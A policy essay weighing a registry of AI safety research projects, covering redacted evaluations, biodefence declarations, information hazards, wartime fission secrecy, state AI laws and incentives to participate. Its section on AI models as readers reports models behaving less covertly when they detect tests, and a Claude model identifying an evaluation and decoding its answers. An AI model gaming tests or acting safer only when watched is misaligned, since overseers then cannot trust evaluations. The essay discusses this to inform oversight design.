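The assessment of research speed shows how much a company may still withhold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers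 how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, so their reports may be fuller.

Access nevertheless revealed uncertainty that the public could not have known about. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, explains that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a plausible chance that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's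 early-warning threshold. The public statement left out the uncertainty about the speedup, although it was not clearly false. A registry that companies filled in themselves could easily have similar omissions.

Embedded teams have limits too. Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His firm sells security services, but it is hard to dispute that six people are few for a company with thousands of employees. A registry could make such a team more useful by showing it on its first day which studies had stopped early or fallen behind.

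The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and relies on auditors hired by the six companies themselves. The companies have until the end of December to hire them, and there are no audits yet. Cotra's September essay suggests that if auditors had to publish their evidence and methods, other scientists could tell which auditors were competent, and a company would gain less by hiring a friendly one. The accord's published milestones don't include this requirement.

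In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) raised a related worry about an earlier plan for government review. She argued that a scheme designed with the companies under review could not be independent, and that outside researchers depend on those companies for access and computing power. METR refuses payment for its evaluations but, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, uses free access and computing credits from developers. Hatheway wants a network of research institutes with their own computers and stable funding. A compulsory registry would also make researchers a little less dependent on developers, because a company could not withdraw its records from an evaluator whose last report it disliked.

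### What happened when governments declared their own research

Governments have been filing declarations about sensitive research for almost 40 years. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but permits research on defences against them. Defensive research can be hard to tell apart from weapons work, since a laboratory that develops a vaccine may need to grow the germ. In 1986 the convention's members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion, and in 1991 they extended the exchange to national biodefence programmes.

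The biodefence form covers much of what a project registry would contain. A government states whether it has a programme and, if so, describes the programme's aims, main areas of research, funding and use of contractors. For each important site, it gives the location, the number and type of staff, the size of the secure laboratories, the kinds of germs under study and the policy on publishing results. However, the government reports by programme and site, so one entry may cover dozens of studies.

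For most of the scheme's history, fewer than half of the members filed in a given year, though somewhat more than half have done so recently. Members have agreed that everyone should file, but a government that doesn't faces no penalty. Only a minority of those that file publish their declarations, and the others share them only with fellow members. Some small countries may fail to file because they lack staff or have nothing to declare, so a missing declaration is not necessarily a sign of guilt.

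Nobody routinely checks the declarations either. When the Soviet Union began filing them in 1987, it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. Its declarations did not reveal the programme. The West learned the most about it from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Russia then declared some of its past work, but American officials complained for years that its declarations did not establish whether it had dismantled the whole programme.

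Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001, arguing that inspections would endanger biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information without catching countries determined to cheat. AI developers might well raise similar objections to inspections of their research.

The comparison makes an AI registry look somewhat worse than it should. No higher authority can punish a government for a false declaration, but a government could fine a company for one, if it were more willing to collect fines than the FDA has been with clinical trials. And although the declarations were a poor way to find deliberately hidden programmes, they have probably helped honest governments reassure one another, as their designers intended.

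Embedded evaluators could supply the check that the convention lacks. Suppose a developer has 220 safety projects and registers only 200, leaving out the 20 most embarrassing. An evaluator who checked the registry for 15 of the 220, picked at random, would have about a 77% chance of finding at least one missing. The evaluator would have to draw the sample from payroll records or computing logs, because a list from the safety department might omit the same 20.

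## What could a registry reveal that should stay private?

Records that list a project's methods, dates, staff and computing power would help officials most, but they would also help anyone else who read them, possibly including criminals, hostile governments, competitors and AI models. How much harm these readers could do depends on what a record contains and how much of it they could already find elsewhere.

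### Kinds of information hazard

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) classified the ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that lets a well-prepared reader work out the details. An attention hazard arises when somebody draws attention to a dangerous idea that is already public. People who want to do harm have many options and may not know which would work best, so a list of the dangers that most worry experts could save them a lot of searching.

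Other hazards depend more on who is reading. An enemy hazard is information that makes an adversary stronger. An intellectual property hazard is the risk that another company will obtain a company's valuable knowledge, which can hurt the company that loses its advantage even if nobody wishes it harm. A knowing-too-much hazard makes people targets because of what they know. Bostrom also describes databases that do harm while working as designed, such as a government's records on its citizens, which a later and worse government might inherit.

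Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of sharing information. He also recognised that people can disagree on what counts as a hazard. A criminal on the run would consider it a hazard if the police learned where he was, though most people would be glad. Similarly, a developer might want to hide that it had abandoned a safety study, even though an official would need to know.

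### What a single record could expose

Unfixed weaknesses are probably the most urgent thing to keep private. If a team registers a study of how to bypass a popular chatbot's safeguards, a title that gives the model and the type of weakness would show attackers where to look, even if the record omits the technique. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the company about 90 days to fix it before they publish. A fixed delay works less well for AI, because a developer may not know how to fix a trained model and cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

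Researchers already publish many papers on how safeguards fail, so a registry would mainly add early notice of which weaknesses were still unfixed. Hiding this work completely would also have a downside, because other developers' models may have the same weaknesses, and their staff can't fix problems they don't know about.

Tests of dangerous abilities contain more sensitive material. Staff on project B, the developer's private study of whether a model helps beginners with dangerous biology, have to write down hazardous tasks and what a good answer would look like. None of this needs to go in a registry. The general topic is much less sensitive, because developers already disclose in their system cards that they test for help with biological weapons. But a topic narrow enough to single out one germ or technique could create an attention hazard.

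Test results are harder to classify. A finding that one model helps beginners far more than its rivals do would show malicious users which model to choose, but officials and business customers also have good reasons to want it. The number of volunteers and the effect size that would count as worrying seem fairly safe to publish, and outsiders would need both to judge the study.

Some safety methods also make models more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential way of training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. Safety was among their aims, but developers later used the method to turn language models into commercial chatbots. A registry that described a method like this could help a careless developer as much as a careful one. However, those researchers published their method, as most university teams intend to do, and for such teams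 a registry would only reveal the work a year or so earlier. A registry would make more difference to research inside companies, which might never be published. But a company that keeps a safety method secret also prevents everyone else from using it.

The public has less reason to want trade secrets kept private. A record's dates, staff and computing power could help a competitor guess a model's release date and size, but a company's lost profit doesn't endanger anyone else. The public would have more reason to worry if the disclosure helped a less careful developer catch up.

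There is some evidence that openness can make people less frank. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. After the committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, members seemed less willing to dissent, and the quality of debate seemed to fall. A registry would not publish conversations, so its effect would probably be smaller. Still, researchers who expected journalists and rivals to read their plans might describe them blandly or avoid awkward questions.

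Researchers' names are the easiest sensitive detail to leave out. H. Lindqvist, who leads project A, the university study of lie detection, will presumably publish a paper about it under her name, so naming her in the registry adds little risk. Naming the specialists in project B would add more. They know which hazardous tasks the model can help with, which would make them more attractive to a spy or a blackmailer, and outsiders might not otherwise know they were involved. The registry could list a shared address so that other researchers could contact the team without learning who was on it.

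### What three records reveal together

Suppose that the registry removes all of this material, and a reviewer approves each record separately. The records for the three invented projects might then look like this:

| Project | What the public record states | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| A | A university team is testing whether a lie detector built for one model works on others. It expects to finish in late January 2027. | Nothing |
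| B | A developer is testing a model's help with biology from January to June 2026. It will use project A's detector to check whether the model is hiding what it knows. | The developer, the model and the tasks |
| C | A government institute is testing an unreleased model's hacking ability in May 2026. It will also use project A's detector. | The developer and the model |

A reader who sees all three records could infer that projects B and C probably concern the same model, that the model is nearly finished, and that the developer may release it soon after June. If so, the developer and the government are both testing whether the model is dangerous, in two different fields. The reader could also infer that both tests rely on a detector that may not be shown to work on new models until about seven months after project B ends. None of the records states any of this, but a competitor could use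 it to plan its own release, and a malicious user would learn that the safety tests might have missed something.

Each clue would make it more likely, though not certain, that B and C concern the same model. Suppose five developers are equally likely to have supplied the model in project C, so there is a 20% chance that it came from project B's developer. If testers always use project A's detector on that developer's models, but on only a fifth of other developers' models, the shared detector raises the chance to 56%. If only half of the other developers would have a model ready for testing in May, the chance rises to 71%. Public news about which companies were preparing a release might then identify the developer.

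A reviewer who approved records one at a time would miss this, and checking every combination would soon become impossible. A registry with 1,000 records has 499,500 possible pairs, almost all of them harmless. The most revealing detail in the example is the reference to project A, but cross-references like this would also be among the registry's more useful features because they show readers who relies on whose work.

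A determined analyst could already attempt the same thing with job advertisements, papers and news reports. A registry would make the work faster by putting the facts in one place and in a common format. This would also help honest researchers, so it is hard to remove the danger without making the registry less useful.

### The Defense Department's refusal

The Defense Department refused to contribute to FEDRIP, the voluntary successor to SSIE, although GAO found in 1984 that it was technically able to send its records. The Secretary of Defense believed that spreading information about defence research in progress would increase the risk to national security, even if the projects were unclassified. The department kept the information in its own technical centre and generally gave access only to government agencies and to contractors, grantees and consultants with a "need to know".

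GAO did not explain why unclassified records would be dangerous together, or test whether they were. Aggregation is a likely reason, since officials presumably considered each project harmless when they left it unclassified. But the department may have been more worried about who would read the records, because companies sold the public access to FEDRIP. The department had previously been one of SSIE's largest contributors, so it had not always considered a central list too dangerous.

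A similar exemption for frontier developers would leave out many of the projects that officials most wanted to see. But some exemption seems unavoidable. Even the presidential commission that in 1984 wanted to make FEDRIP compulsory accepted that national security should limit what went into it.

### What readers could learn from gaps

Leaving a sensitive project out of a registry may not hide it. Aaron Scher warned in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* that a novice might look for dangerous topics by checking what the registry omits. Those topics currently have some protection because no one has a clear picture of the field.

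A gap is informative only if readers know why it is there. Suppose AI safety has 100 topics and a registry omits five because they are dangerous. If another 40 are missing because researchers didn't report them, a reader who picks a gap at random has an 11% chance of finding a dangerous topic. If only five others are missing for that reason, the chance is 50%. Scher's worry therefore applies more to a compulsory, nearly complete registry than to a voluntary one that few people use. A novice would also need a list of all 100 topics to see what was missing, and anyone with that list would already know about the dangerous ones.

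Scher's own doubt, that the argument would count against any clear picture of the field, seems fair. Surveys and textbooks also show what a field covers, and few people would want to abolish them. This is a good reason not to treat the argument as decisive, but it doesn't rule out the risk. A registry, unlike a textbook, would show which subjects had recently disappeared.

Scher also points out that registering a study and then publishing nothing may reveal too much. If the developer in project B finished its study and stayed silent, readers might suspect that the model had done alarmingly well. In medicine, silence would be weak evidence, because more than a third of the clinical trial results that DeVito and colleagues checked had never reached the register. It would be stronger evidence if most AI developers reported on time. But a rule forcing researchers to publish everything they found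 could be worse, because some results are dangerous.

### Nuclear fission

Nuclear fission is probably the best-known case of scientists withholding research and an outsider noticing. By early 1939, physicists knew that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb.

According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and several colleagues tried that spring to stop publication outside the dictatorships. Authors would still send their papers to journals, to prove later who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them and cooperating laboratories would exchange copies privately. Leading American and British physicists agreed to take part, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, partly because a news agency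 had mistakenly reported that Americans had already announced the team's main discovery. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Both countries then began official research, which is fairly direct evidence that publication can speed up dangerous work.

A second attempt in 1940 was more successful. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, proposed a censorship committee within the National Research Council, a scientific body that advised the government. Journal editors who were unsure about a paper on uranium sent it to Breit, who usually consulted a small group of physicists before recommending whether to print it. The scheme was voluntary, but the official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes it as "very successful in preventing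 publication". War work soon occupied most American physicists, however, so very few papers reached the committee after that, and the journals would have published less even without censorship.

Outsiders noticed the change. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" and noted that *The Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, now appeared once a month instead of twice. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov realised that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one, according to The New York Review of Books.

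Flyorov's inference only partly supports Scher's worry, because Flyorov was a nuclear physicist who had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* suggests that someone else might not have noticed the missing articles. Flyorov also learned only that a project probably existed, not how to build a bomb.

It is also unclear how much his letter mattered. The historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that a Soviet spy had already sent Moscow a British report on the feasibility of a bomb in October 1941. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived, including some about German work.

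Soviet physicists seem to have got more practical help from published research than from noticing the missing papers, which made Flyorov suspicious. Holloway says that two of them relied heavily on a method published by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, to calculate how much uranium a bomb would need. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish the paper. So withholding the most dangerous details still seems worthwhile, even if an expert will notice that something is missing.

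The benefits of secrecy are easy to exaggerate, though. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish the measurement. German scientists later concluded the opposite and gave up on carbon. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the German graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any Fermi considered, so using it would probably have been impractical anyway.

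Secrecy also kept the measurement from allies. Weart notes that British scientists, too, still considered carbon an unlikely choice. AI safety could suffer in the same way if a company hid a useful method from every other safety team in order to keep it from hostile governments. The 1939 plan tried to avoid this problem by letting trusted laboratories exchange papers, and a registry could do something similar by showing different readers different parts of a record.

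A registry would look most like the journals of 1942 if many records on one subject vanished at about the same time. Leaving a sensitive project out from the start would be less noticeable than removing its record later. Keeping old versions of records would help officials hold companies to their plans, but it would also show everyone which projects had been removed.

### AI models as readers

AI systems might make good use of a registry, as Scher expected, but a model might also learn from the registry how researchers plan to test it. The records could appear in its training data or web search results.

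Models can often recognise tests already. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that models were less likely to act covertly when they thought they were being tested. A model that recognises a test could therefore look safer than it is in ordinary use.

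Published safety research can also affect later models. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had repeated details from a fictional scenario in one of the company's safety experiments. Anthropic traced this to published transcripts of the experiment that had ended up in the model's training data. In March 2026 it described a more deliberate case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was taking a test of its ability to find information online and twice identified the test, then found and decoded the answers.

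None of these cases involved a registry, and a short registry entry would reveal much less than the transcripts or answers did. A model could do little with the knowledge that a government institute would test its hacking ability in May. The exact questions and scoring rules would be more useful to it, and would also help human attackers most. Models can already read many papers on how researchers test them, so a registry would mainly add information about future tests.

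This conflicts with preregistration, because a team that publishes its main measure in advance may also reveal it to a model. The problem is worst for Thomas and colleagues' safeguard of filing a method and then running it on the next model, because the developer could train that model on the filed method. For some studies this wouldn't matter, since a model that reads about project A's lie detector may be unable to alter the internal activity that the detector measures. For tests of whether a model is hiding its abilities, it would be safer to file the details privately and publish them afterward.

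## What would reporting cost, and who would take part?

Filing a method privately takes about as much work as publishing it, and somebody has to pay for it. In 1984 GAO asked government agencies what it cost to send records to FEDRIP, the voluntary federal register. The National Science Foundation, which did not take part, estimated that joining would require about $250,000 and three new full-time employees. NIH, which already took part, reported a cost of less than $100 a year.

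### What the $100 left out

The foundation kept its project summaries on paper. To join, it would have had to computerise about 14,000 of them a year and devise an index. The $250,000 is about $18 per summary, or roughly three times that in today's money. It doesn't include the time programme managers would have spent choosing index terms. NIH had already computerised and indexed its records for its own use, so it only had to copy them onto a tape twice a year.

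The $100 was only the cost of sharing records that NIH would have kept anyway. NIH's database cost more than half a million dollars a year to run and supplied FEDRIP with records of roughly 23,500 projects, or about $25 a year per project. The Department of Agriculture spent $850,000 on a similar database and supplied records of nearly 30,000 projects, or about $28 each.

A funder of AI safety research that already lists its grants would be in NIH's position. A frontier developer might be closer to the foundation's, even if it tracks its projects carefully, because somebody would have to rewrite internal notes for outside readers. If the field had 1,500 projects, and each record took two hours to write and half an hour to update every quarter, researchers would spend 6,000 hours on records in the first year. That is about three and a half full-time jobs, or $600,000 at $100 an hour. A developer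 with 220 projects would need 880 hours, or about half of one employee's year.

If the developer gave its records the kind of legal review that companies gave their answers to METR, the review could easily take more time than the writing. Five hours of review per record would raise the developer's total from 880 hours to 1,980. That is still a small amount of work for a company with thousands of employees, but the review would discourage staff from registering anything they could leave out.

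A registry could save money by collecting less information about each project. Japan published a yearly list of about 1,600 projects under way at 650 government research institutes, with titles but no summaries. That must have been cheap to compile, but titles alone rarely show a team's method.

### Reports that developers already owe

A registry could make frontier developers repeat work, because they already have to file a good deal of safety information. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Felstead notes that it requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report to the authorities. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers that follow it send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and a safety framework, which describes how the company handles severe risks. OpenAI, Anthropic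 and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these companies to publish a safety framework and, whenever they release a new model, a transparency report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

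New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by New York and California as identical (*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). New York adds a register of developers. No large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). Under the amendment as introduced, the statement must name the company's main owners and three people to contact, and the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

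Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which applies in stages from 2027. It requires similar frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says developers must also send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of risks from internal use. From 2028, an independent auditor must check the developer's compliance each year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The other two states do not require such an audit.

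The table compares these duties with the fields in project A's sample record, assuming that the developer has signed the European code.

| Fields in the sample record | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution and contact | Company only | Company only | Company only | Company only |
| Lead researcher and team | No | No | No | No |
| Aim and method | Tests of the model | Summary of risk assessments | Summary of risk assessments | Summary of risk assessments |
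| Models and computing power | Both | Model only | Model only | Model only |
| Start, expected end and status | No | No | No | No |
| Results | Tests of the model | Summary of risk assessments | Summary of risk assessments | Summary of risk assessments |

All four would probably receive some account of the results of project B, the developer's biology test, if the company finished the test and relied on it. None would learn when the study began or whether the company had abandoned it. Project A falls outside all of these rules because the university that runs it trains no frontier model. New York also explicitly exempts academic research at the state's own universities.

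A registry would overlap with these laws mainly on results, and it could avoid most of the repetition by linking to reports that companies already publish. SB 53 similarly lets a company comply by including the required information in a longer document, such as a system card. One system card could therefore cover much of what all three states require companies to publish.

Confidential reports are harder to combine. If a model escaped its developer's control and somebody died, the company would have 15 days to tell California's emergency office and 72 hours to tell New York's AI office. Illinois also allows 72 hours but requires the company to report to both its emergency agency and its attorney general. The company would also have to send a report to the European authorities. California can choose to accept an equivalent federal report instead of its own, and New York can do the same if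 it receives a copy. Companies would tolerate a project registry much more easily if it had a similar rule than if it added a fifth form.

### Why a developer might report or refuse

The most obvious benefit of reporting is finding collaborators. Three developers designing similar biology tests could share the cost of recruiting volunteers, or agree on a common measure so that officials could compare their models. A university team might also offer to run part of the study. Smaller groups would probably gain more from this than the largest developers, which already employ many of the relevant specialists.

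A record could also help researchers claim credit. If another group published first, a team could point to the date on its record to show that it had the idea independently. But a better-funded group could also take the idea from the record and might finish sooner. Researchers who fear this will probably register late or describe their methods vaguely.

Two studies by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein suggest that the fear of being scooped is reasonable but exaggerated. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, to identify teams that had independently worked on the same structure. *Scooped!* found that the losing team's paper was only 2.5% less likely to be published and received about 45% of the two papers' combined citations. The biologists they surveyed expected the losing team to do considerably worse. AI researchers may face harsher penalties,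 since some results are out of date within months. Companies also care more about customers than citations.

Hill and Stein's other study, *Race to the Bottom*, found that proteins that looked more important attracted more competition, and that teams finished those structures faster but less accurately. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. A registry could make rushing worse in AI safety by showing researchers how many rivals they had on an important problem. It could also let a team take its time by showing that nobody else was working on its problem. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger, but a rushed test that led people to wrongly believe a model was safe could do far more harm than an inaccurate protein structure.

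Companies would also worry about lawsuits. Suppose project B's developer registers its test, stops it early and releases the model, and somebody later uses the model to hurt people. The victims' lawyers could cite the registry entry as evidence that the company knew about the danger. Neither New York's law nor Illinois's lets individuals sue for violations, but victims might still sue under ordinary negligence law. A company without a registry entry would be in a better position, at least until the court ordered it to produce internal documents.

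An inaccurate record could also cause legal trouble. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might fear that leaving a project marked "under way" months after its staff had moved on would count as misleading. The exception would probably protect an honest mistake, but cautious lawyers may still prefer the company to say as little as possible. Lawmakers could reduce this fear by promising not to punish companies for errors they correct promptly.

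### What competition law allows

Rivals who tell each other their plans can also face legal problems under competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive this test, but that companies may still avoid cooperating because an investigation is expensive and its outcome uncertain.

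The antitrust risk depends on what companies do with the information. If a developer reads a public record and independently decides to study something else, it has made no agreement that a court could condemn. But if two developers agree that one will study biological risks and the other hacking, to avoid duplication, their agreement resembles dividing a market. A court might still accept it if the research was not itself a product and both companies shared the results. Felstead warns that even an unspoken understanding to specialise could attract suspicion if it reduced competition.

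Dates are another problem, since a project's timetable can hint at when a model will be released. Felstead cites projected release dates as an example of commercially sensitive information, because competitors who know them may compete less hard. A registry that only developers could read might look more suspicious than a public one, since customers would not see what the companies were exchanging.

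American law offers some protection for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must apply the rule of reason to companies that carry out a joint research venture under a contract. If the companies also notify the government, anyone who successfully sues them can recover only the actual damages, instead of three times as much. The act covers the "collection, exchange, and analysis of research" information, which seems to describe a registry well. However, it excludes exchanges about prices, sales and marketing that the research doesn't reasonably require, and it wouldn't protect companies that shared plans informally.

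Organisations that develop standards can file a notification too, so some of the work of the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might qualify. Felstead also describes a procedure that lets companies ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a proposed arrangement. The founders of a voluntary registry would be wise to ask first, though a favourable reply would not stop private parties from suing.

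Older government guidance was more reassuring. In guidelines issued in 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised not to challenge most research collaborations if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. But the promise would have done little for a registry that included nearly every frontier developer, because too few rivals would have remained outside it.

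Congress could remove more of the doubt. A 2015 law lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaching competition law, and a draft federal bill would extend it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That exemption might cover a warning about a weakness that attackers could exploit, but probably not a plan to study one. Felstead favours a draft from the Law Reform Institute that would let companies exchange information to prevent, investigate or reduce the risks of frontier models. The draft might cover the timing of ordinary safety research, depending on how courts read "investigate".

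Competition law is probably not the main obstacle, since the plans for a standards body suggest that the largest developers will cooperate when they want to. A compulsory registry would also largely avoid the problem. Felstead explains that companies would not violate competition law by pausing their work if the law required it, and the same reasoning should apply to filing records that the law requires.

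### Why rival governments might join

No country's law would cover the whole field, and governments that compete over AI have less reason to trust one another than companies do. But *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the survey of research priorities, argues that accidents and malicious use would harm every country. Its "areas of mutual interest", the work that rivals can share without harming their own interests, include ways of verifying claims about AI systems, standards for managing risk, and thresholds for when a model is too dangerous. It compares this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety.

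The contributors came from 11 countries and included researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and staff of several governments' AI safety institutes. This shows researchers on both sides can agree which subjects matter. But they contributed as individuals, so no government or company committed itself to anything. It is also much easier to agree that a subject is worth studying than to tell a rival who is studying it and how far they have got.

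The comparison with aircraft has limits too. Boeing and Airbus sell to many of the same airlines and need approval from the same regulators, which can ground unsafe planes. The United States and China have no common regulator for AI, and each may suspect that the other's safety research has military uses. For example, research on how to keep a model from helping hackers could also help a government build a model that is better at hacking.

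Governments that already cooperate would be easier to persuade. In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union but not China, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Members have since tested models together in several languages, which requires them to discuss methods beforehand. They could exchange basic records of their other projects with little extra effort, and they don't compete for customers. The main difficulty would be work like project C, because the developer would have to let the institute register the test, at least in a registry that only the other institutes could see.

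The United States and China might be able to start with something smaller in the dialogue on AI that they announced in September 2026. They could exchange lists of university projects that the researchers already intend to publish, such as project A. Neither government would give up much, and each would learn whether the other kept its lists up to date. They would have less reason to disclose work on dangerous abilities. The history of biodefence declarations suggests that even governments that have promised to exchange such information often don't, so a first agreement would be more useful if it covered records that each side could check against published papers.

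### Ways to secure participation

Of the obvious options, only a law could make developers register research they fund themselves and don't plan to publish. The New York amendment, as introduced, lets the state's AI office consider further reporting requirements, so the office could perhaps ask for a list of safety projects without new legislation. Illinois's auditors could help enforce a similar duty because, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers have to give them all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents.

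The fines would have to be larger than those in the current laws. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same limits in Illinois. The smallest companies these rules would normally cover have $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. A company might sensibly pay that much to hide a valuable project. Fines would work better if they rose with revenue, as McKernon and colleagues suggested for model registries.

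The federal government may also override state laws. The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill on frontier AI in the House of Representatives, originally barred states from placing new duties on developers in three areas, including "risk transparency", which would probably cover a state registry of safety research. In November 2026 one of the bill's sponsors proposed letting more protective state laws stand, but had not released the full text by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

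A compulsory national registry is possible but seems unlikely soon. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier developers, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under a divided government. The FRONTIER Act would not affect states' purchasing rules, so a state could perhaps refuse to buy AI from companies that don't register their safety research.

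Conditions on grants would be easier to introduce. The Grace Commission, a presidential commission, recommended that every federal research grant and contract require the recipient to supply material for FEDRIP. It also wanted each sponsor to document that nobody else had done or was doing the same work. The commission estimated that these and other measures would save $225.5 million over three years, but it gave only four possible examples of duplication, so the figure deserves little weight. The reporting condition is still sensible, and NIH's RePORTER already works in much the same way. A few large funders could bring most university and non-profit work into a registry this way, but they could not require project B to report.

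Journals and conferences could refuse to publish unregistered studies, as medical journals have done since 2005. This would reach some company researchers who want academic recognition, including those whose employers do not take grants. But researchers could still post unregistered work online. A conference that acted alone might lose good submissions to its competitors, so the main conferences would have to adopt the rule together.

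Under a reciprocity rule, only those who contribute records may read other people's. Staats thought SSIE's agencies lacked a reason to report, and this rule would have given them one. But it can also make it hard to attract a registry's first members. Suppose a developer loses 3 units of value by joining, and for each other member it gains 2 from reading that member's records and loses 1 from being read. If six developers joined, each would gain 2 overall. A developer that joined alone would lose 3, so each might wait for the others. They could solve this by agreeing to join only if at least four others do.

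A leading developer might still refuse. If its records are worth more to rivals than theirs are to it, it could gain 1 unit of value and lose 2 for every other member, so each new member would make joining less attractive. Reciprocity would therefore work best among institutes and companies at a similar level. Unless the registry made exceptions, reciprocity would also exclude the public, small teams with nothing yet to contribute, and officials who have no research of their own.

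No single measure would get all three invented projects to register. A grant condition would cover project A. Project B would register only if required by law or by a customer with enough purchasing power to insist. For project C, the government could order its institute to register its tests, and the institute could include permission to do so in its next agreement with a developer.

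## How could a registry be useful without exposing sensitive work?

Developers and government institutes would have less reason to withhold a project if they could control who read about it. A registry could publish only harmless records, or show different parts of a record to different readers. It could instead keep every record closed and tell teams when their work overlaps, or leave the records with the organisations that wrote them.

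To compare these designs, suppose each of the three invented projects has a close counterpart. Another university plans to test whether lie detectors work across models, as project A does. Another developer is designing a biology test similar to project B. Another country's institute is about to test the hacking ability of the same unreleased model as project C. A good registry would put each pair of teams in touch early without telling everyone else about B and C.

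### An open public list

FEDRIP, the voluntary federal register of the 1980s, was open to the public, who had to pay to search it. According to GAO, contributors had to supply each project's title, aims, methods, dates, investigators and organisations, but could leave out its funding. An AI safety registry could use much the same form. An editor would check each filing for dangerous details before publishing it, and a team working on the same project would find it with an ordinary search.

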